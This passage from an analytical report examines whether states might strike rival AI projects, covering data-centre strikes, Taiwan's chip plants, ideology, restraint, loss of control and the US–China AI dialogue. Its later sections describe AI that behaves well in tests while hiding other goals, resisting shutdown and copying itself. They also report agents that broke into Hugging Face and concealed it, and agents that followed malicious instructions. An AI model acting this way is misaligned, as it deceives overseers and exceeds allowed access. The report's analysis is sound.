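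In the earlier example, a 4 per cent chance of nuclear war deterred a state that feared only worse bargains, even if its strike was certain to stop the rival's project. If the strike has only an even chance of stopping the project, a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war is enough to deter the state. A strike on a data centre would more often delay a project than end it, so such a state would probably accept only a very low risk of nuclear war.

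The victim could also retaliate by striking the attacker's data centres. The United States has invested far more in data centres than any other country, so it could lose more than China in such an exchange. Both countries would also end up weaker than a third state that had stayed out. A cyberattack would be less likely than a physical strike to lead to war, but also less likely to destroy the chips.

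The fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet and American leaders through several crises, and a government would need an extraordinary reason to risk such a war for a delay of a few months. Delaney's reasons for thinking China might still act all depend on its leaders expecting to lose their sovereignty otherwise. If they expected only slower growth or weaker exports, they would have no comparable reason.

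### Taiwan's chip plants

An attack on the physical infrastructure behind AI is more likely to come from a conflict over Taiwan than from a surprise strike on a data centre. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that factories in Taiwan fabricate and package most AI chips, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has long refused to rule out taking it by force, so it could start a war there for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

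A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island could cut off new chips without any strike on the American mainland, but it would not affect the chips already in data centres. Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and adds 10 a year, 8 of them from Taiwan, while China has 2 and adds 2 a year from its own factories. After two years, the United States would have five times as much computing power as China (30 units to 6) if Taiwanese supply continued, but about 2.3 times as much (14 to 6) if that supply stopped at the start.

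The loss would therefore reduce an American lead gradually, which would matter much more over five or ten years than to a Chinese government that expects superintelligence within months. American controls on chip exports strengthen China's motive, because it has less to lose from a halt in production if it cannot buy the best chips anyway. But Chinese industry also uses many other Taiwanese chips, and a war would cut China off from much of its trade.

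Such a war would be hard to classify. China might invade mainly to take territory and regard the damage to American AI as a bonus, or it might have long considered invading and choose when to do so out of fear of American AI. The United States might destroy the plants itself to stop China from capturing them, which would be an attempt to prevent a power shift during a war that had started for other reasons.

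Fighting over Taiwan would also weaken the restraints on attacking data centres elsewhere. Delaney observes that further attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once it was already at war with China.

### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear strategy, a state can ride out an attack if it can survive it and still respond, so it does not have to fire at the first warning. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this idea to AGI. A state that could withstand a rival's early lead would have less reason to attack to prevent it. Preparations might include protecting nuclear forces and their communications, fixing weaknesses in essential software, and being ready to adopt AGI quickly after someone else has built it.

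In the bargaining example, a hostile B with AGI could cut A's share from 7 to 1. If A's preparations kept its share from falling below 4, A would stand to lose 3 instead of 6. A strike that was certain to work, at a loss of 2 to A, would then be worthwhile only if the chance that B was hostile exceeded two in three, up from one in three. If B could cut A's share only to 5, the strike would never be worthwhile.

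B can also make an attack less worthwhile by protecting its project. If A's possible loss is the original 6, a strike with less than a one-in-three chance of working would never be worth launching. Spare chips, copies of the weights stored far away and stronger buildings would all lower that chance. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues more generally that resilience should be a core part of a country's AI strategy.

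The rideout strategy conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. Delaney notes that a government that favoured MAIM might deliberately choose less than the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see what it was building and stop it without bombs. It would be hard to persuade any government to do this, because the same weakness would let criminals and every other foreign state steal the model.

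Unlike an attack, resilience does not require anyone to judge when a rival has gone too far. Preparing for a breakthrough that never comes wastes money, which is a much smaller mistake than starting a war to prevent it. But hardened data centres could look like preparation for a race, because they would let a state continue its project under attack. Protecting power grids, hospitals and nuclear communications would be less alarming, because it would limit what a rival could do with AGI but would not help the defender build it first.

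Building resilience would not reassure leaders who expect superintelligence to overcome any defence, so they might still want to attack. Against the more limited advantages that Fearon and other sceptics expect from AGI, resilience offers much of the protection that an attack is supposed to bring, without the risk of nuclear war.

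## Ideology and the fear of losing control in the AI rivalry

How much a government would risk to stop a rival's AI project depends on what it expects the rival to do with a lead. American writers often base that expectation on China's political system, while Chinese officials and commentators more often base theirs on how the United States has used the power it already has.

### How each side describes the other's AI

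Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known American version in his June 2024 essay "The Free World Must Prevail". He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues summarise his plan as follows: a healthy lead would give the United States time to make the technology safe, and it could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. They object that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. They add that he seemed to assume that China would not start a preventive war in the meantime, and that the United States could afterwards intimidate the Chinese government or even overthrow it without unacceptable harm. A Chinese leader who took the essay for American policy would have had a strong motive for preventive war.

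In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) argues that the most significant risks of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds and uses it. He describes a Communist Party that tolerates no independent centres of power, and laws that require every company to help the intelligence services. He writes that the Party's need to protect its own rule "cannot coexist with a U.S.-led international order". Haas expects leaders who see a wide ideological gap to hold this same belief that conflict is inevitable.

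Chinese texts contain more complaints about American conduct. Global Times blamed CNAS's discussion of bombing Chinese data centres on a "tech-hegemony mindset" and Cold War fantasy. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes drawing ideological lines to obstruct other countries' AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes one Chinese scholar who named Taiwan as a source of friction and another who named new American limits on remote access to advanced chips. Because a state-run newspaper chose whom to quote, this is weak evidence of what Chinese experts think in general.

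The Chinese Communist Party fears American principles when they might reach China's population. Remler reports that a 2013 directive warned against "universal values" and "Western constitutional democracy". Ten years later, Chinese military commentators argued that Western AI could subtly influence its users because its training data reflects Western political values.

| | Claims about power | Claims about principles |
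|---|---|---|
| American writers on Chinese AI | Better cyberweapons and armed forces; foreign dependence on cheap Chinese models | Censorship and surveillance; Party doctrine in exported models |
| Chinese writers on American AI | Chip controls; threats of force; dominance of the technology | Western political values in models that Chinese people might use |

The claims about power would mostly still hold if China's government changed. A democratic China with the same models would have the same cyberweapons, and Remler accepts that any capable AI without safeguards brings some of these risks. He argues that Party rule makes the risks worse because Chinese companies cannot refuse to help the state. American companies have more freedom to refuse, but their government can buy what they make. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, mention recent Pentagon awards to Anthropic,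 Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A hostile description of a regime need not lead to a call for force. Remler's six recommendations are about testing Chinese models, publishing the results, warning users and working with allies.

### Contagion, hostility and misjudgement

AI could spread political principles even if there is no revolution for people to imitate. A chatbot's answers about Taiwan or free speech may reflect its developer's politics, and Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models. Remler says these models align more closely with the Chinese Communist Party with every release.

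Fear of ideological contagion is nevertheless a poor reason to attack an AI project. A government can ban a foreign model or build its own at far less risk than going to war, and bombing a data centre would not remove copies people had already downloaded. Few Americans sympathise with the Chinese Communist Party, so the United States does not meet Nelson's condition for fear of contagion. The Party has more to fear from liberal ideas, but it screens public AI products before release and is eager to spread AI at home, which suggests it feels in control. If a future AI could persuade a population to overthrow its government, it would be a weapon, and fear of it would be partly fear of a power shift.

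The hostility each side infers from the other's conduct matters more. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the worst case, in which a state with a decisive lead threatens another country's survival. Americans can infer from the Party's treatment of dissidents that it would dominate other countries if it could. Chinese leaders can draw a similar inference from the American attack on Iran in February 2026, which aimed partly at regime change. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the attack is better evidence of how the United States treats weak enemies than of what it would risk against China.

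Donald Trump and Xi Jinping do not talk like ideological enemies. In November 2026 Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That reassurance depends on both men staying in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

Misjudgement could make each side think the other is more hostile than it is. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, although Google DeepMind, a company based in London, had built it. Americans may be making a similar mistake about China's aims. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people linked to the United States have constructed almost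 the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the technology industry lobbies on this theme and has an interest in exaggerating the threat. The threat may still be real, but the industry's interest is a reason to want better evidence.

### An established communist state

China's present government is not much like the revolutionary regimes that France and Iran had when their wars began. The Communist Party took power by revolution in 1949, so foreign governments have had decades to study its army and its aims, and Chinese and American officials meet often. The main causes Walt gives for misjudgement after a revolution, such as the loss of diplomats and doubt about whether the new army will fight, are therefore mostly absent.

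China also no longer calls on foreigners to overthrow their governments, as it did under Mao. It bases its proposals for governing AI on state sovereignty. Remler sees this as the international counterpart of the Party's control at home. That may be right, but an emphasis on sovereignty is still far from what Brissot or Khomeini preached. The United States more openly claims that its principles are valid everywhere, so Chinese leaders may see it as the more revolutionary of the two.

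Haas's theory can still apply, because ideological distance does not depend on a regime being new. The closest precedent is probably the later Soviet Union, an established communist state with nuclear weapons that the United States feared for decades but did not attack.

### Would the United States fear an ally's AGI as much?

It almost certainly would not, judging by how it tolerated the British and French bombs. But Britain and France were both allies and democracies, so we can't tell from them whether alliance or democracy mattered more.

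The United Arab Emirates is a better case for separating a government's principles from its alignment with the United States. It is a monarchy without political parties, yet in 2025 the United States backed a plan to build one of the world's largest AI campuses there with American chips. This suggests that alignment matters more than principles. But American companies are closely involved in the campus, so the case is weak evidence of how the United States would react to AGI that another country controlled alone.

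An ally's AGI might still worry American leaders. The United States would probably use its control of chips and its military protection to press for a share, much as it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up nuclear weapons. An ally that no longer needed American protection could also stop being an ally. Patell and Guest call this a type shift, a change in a state's aims that happens because it has new leaders or because its leaders have more power.

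### How a leading state could promise restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals to believe a promise not to trample them, even if AI made it easy to do so. One obstacle is type shifts. The other is the power shift itself, because the gains from breaking the promise might exceed any penalty.

The model adapts Fearon's work on signalling. The leading state sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival waits, the leader gets its advantage and decides whether to use it. The rival does not know whether the leader is restrained or aggressive.

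Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 50 by trampling its rival and lose 20 in a preventive war. If it gives up 10 in advance to show good faith, it can still end up 40 ahead. An aggressive leader will therefore make this concession as readily as a restrained one, so the rival cannot use it to tell them apart. A penalty of at least 50, imposed only if the leader breaks its promise, works better. Even an aggressive leader would then have no reason to break its word, so the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced.

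Ordinary political penalties are probably much smaller than that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, and other countries could do little to a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several measures, including these:

| Measure | How it could reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives repeated evidence of current aims | Promises are cheap |
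| A rule in AI models' specifications to respect other states' sovereignty | Models would refuse to help with trampling | Developers can't make models refuse reliably, and a secret model could lack the rule |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | Makes an attack harder to order and more damaging politically | A law written for operations by soldiers might not cover an attack by machines |
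| American chips kept in another country and used remotely | That country could seize or destroy them if the promise were broken | The loss might be small beside the gains from trampling |
| Active shields, weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | The United States could not use them to start a war | Either side might deceive the sensors, and the United States would have other weapons |
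| Automatic degradation, which would disable key American assets after an American first strike | The penalty would not depend on anyone's decision | A false alarm could be disastrous |

Patell and Guest call the last three measures speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them now. Some of the milder measures could backfire. For instance, new rules for secret AI-derived weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close. Limits on AI models might also fail to cover technologies that AI had helped invent, or a later model that an earlier one had helped build.

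The best argument for restraint is that even imperfect restraint can prevent a strike. In the earlier example, a strike that was certain to work was worthwhile once the chance that B was hostile exceeded one in three, so measures that lowered A's estimate of that chance from 40 to 30 per cent would prevent it. A rival that expects to catch up also needs the promise of restraint to last only until then. But if A fears losses of 100 from a hostile B and sees no risk of nuclear war, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, and probably none of these measures could bring A's estimate below that.

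Patell and Guest reply to critics who may call restraint a concession to an enemy that the United States would benefit by avoiding a war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. A more serious difficulty is that promises are harder to believe from a state without a record of restraint. The Trump administration held that it did not need Congress's approval to bomb Iran in 2025, so a rival could reasonably doubt that Congress would restrain a later president.

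### Fear that a rival will lose control of its AI

Restraint would not help if the leader lost control of its own AI. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could happen. Training rewards an AI for what it does without revealing why, so a system may behave well in tests and pursue other goals later. If it were much more intelligent than people, it might resist being switched off, spread copies of itself or persuade people to help it.

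The danger of losing control of AI gives states a motive for attack that neither shifting power nor fear of ideology covers. A government might want to stop a friendly and much weaker country's project if it thought the developers were careless, because it would worry more about an accident than about the project's success.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use this motive in their argument for MAIM. Rivals would have reason to sabotage a state's superintelligence project because that state could dominate them if it kept control and endanger everyone if it lost control. But they also warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" in their own project to avoid falling behind a rival.

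Suppose an AI out of control would do A 100 units of harm, as much as a nuclear war. A strike on B would do A 2 units of harm and bring a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, so its total expected harm is 12. If the strike is certain to remove the danger, A does better to attack when it thinks B has more than a 12 per cent chance of losing control, even if B is entirely friendly. But a strike would more often only cause a delay. If the delay lets researchers lower the risk from 15 to 10 per cent, A avoids only 5 units of expected harm and should not attack. A would gain even less if its own project were just as dangerous and continued.

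Recent accidents have made the fear of losing control more concrete. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents show that AI from one country can harm another even when the first country's government doesn't intend it, though the harm was far too small to justify an attack.

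Ideology can still affect whom a government considers careless. Remler dismisses China's AI safety rules as a tool of political control, and reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. A Chinese official could reply that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. The official could also point out that Trump rejected any global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

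### Yudkowsky's proposal to enforce a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued for using force if necessary to prevent a loss of control over AI. In a March 2023 essay for Time, he argued that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone. He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries that agreed to the ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He later explained that he was not calling for the first use of nuclear weapons.

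Yudkowsky's ban would bind the countries that enforce it, whereas under MAIM each state protects its own position. An attack to enforce the ban would therefore be harder to dismiss as a bid for dominance. The ban's supporters can also argue that, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack would usually be enough, because large data centres are visible. Bertrand Russell hoped in the 1940s that threatening the Soviet Union would be enough too.

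The proposal depends heavily on how likely disaster is. In the example above, a state that put the chance of losing control at 95 per cent would accept up to a 93 per cent risk of nuclear war to prevent it. If it put the chance at 5 per cent, it would accept a risk of only 3 per cent. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat at all. Her view supports serious precautions, but probably not risking nuclear war over a single training run.

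Enforcement would also depend on who signs the ban. If the United States and China both joined, it might resemble Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, with strong states threatening weaker ones. If either refused, enforcing the ban against it could mean a war between nuclear powers. The ban could also become harder to enforce over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The enforcers would then have to find many small sites, and would be more likely to attack by mistake, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

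### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have started to discuss the danger of losing control of AI directly with each other. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese version of the agreement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Before the summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had discussed AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48 (2026).

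On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a human who approves an AI's recommendation in seconds would count as involved, and neither country could easily check what the other's commanders do.

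EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other.

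A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick warning might persuade China that it was not under attack. Shared testing methods could also reduce each side's fear that the other was careless. But nothing announced so far would show either government how close the other is to AGI, or stop the country that is ahead from exploiting its advantage. The two countries are still competing for that advantage, and news of the new American chip limits came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

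The channel also depends on each side admitting its failures. A government that has lost control of an AI system will be less willing to say so if it expects its rival to respond by bombing the data centre.
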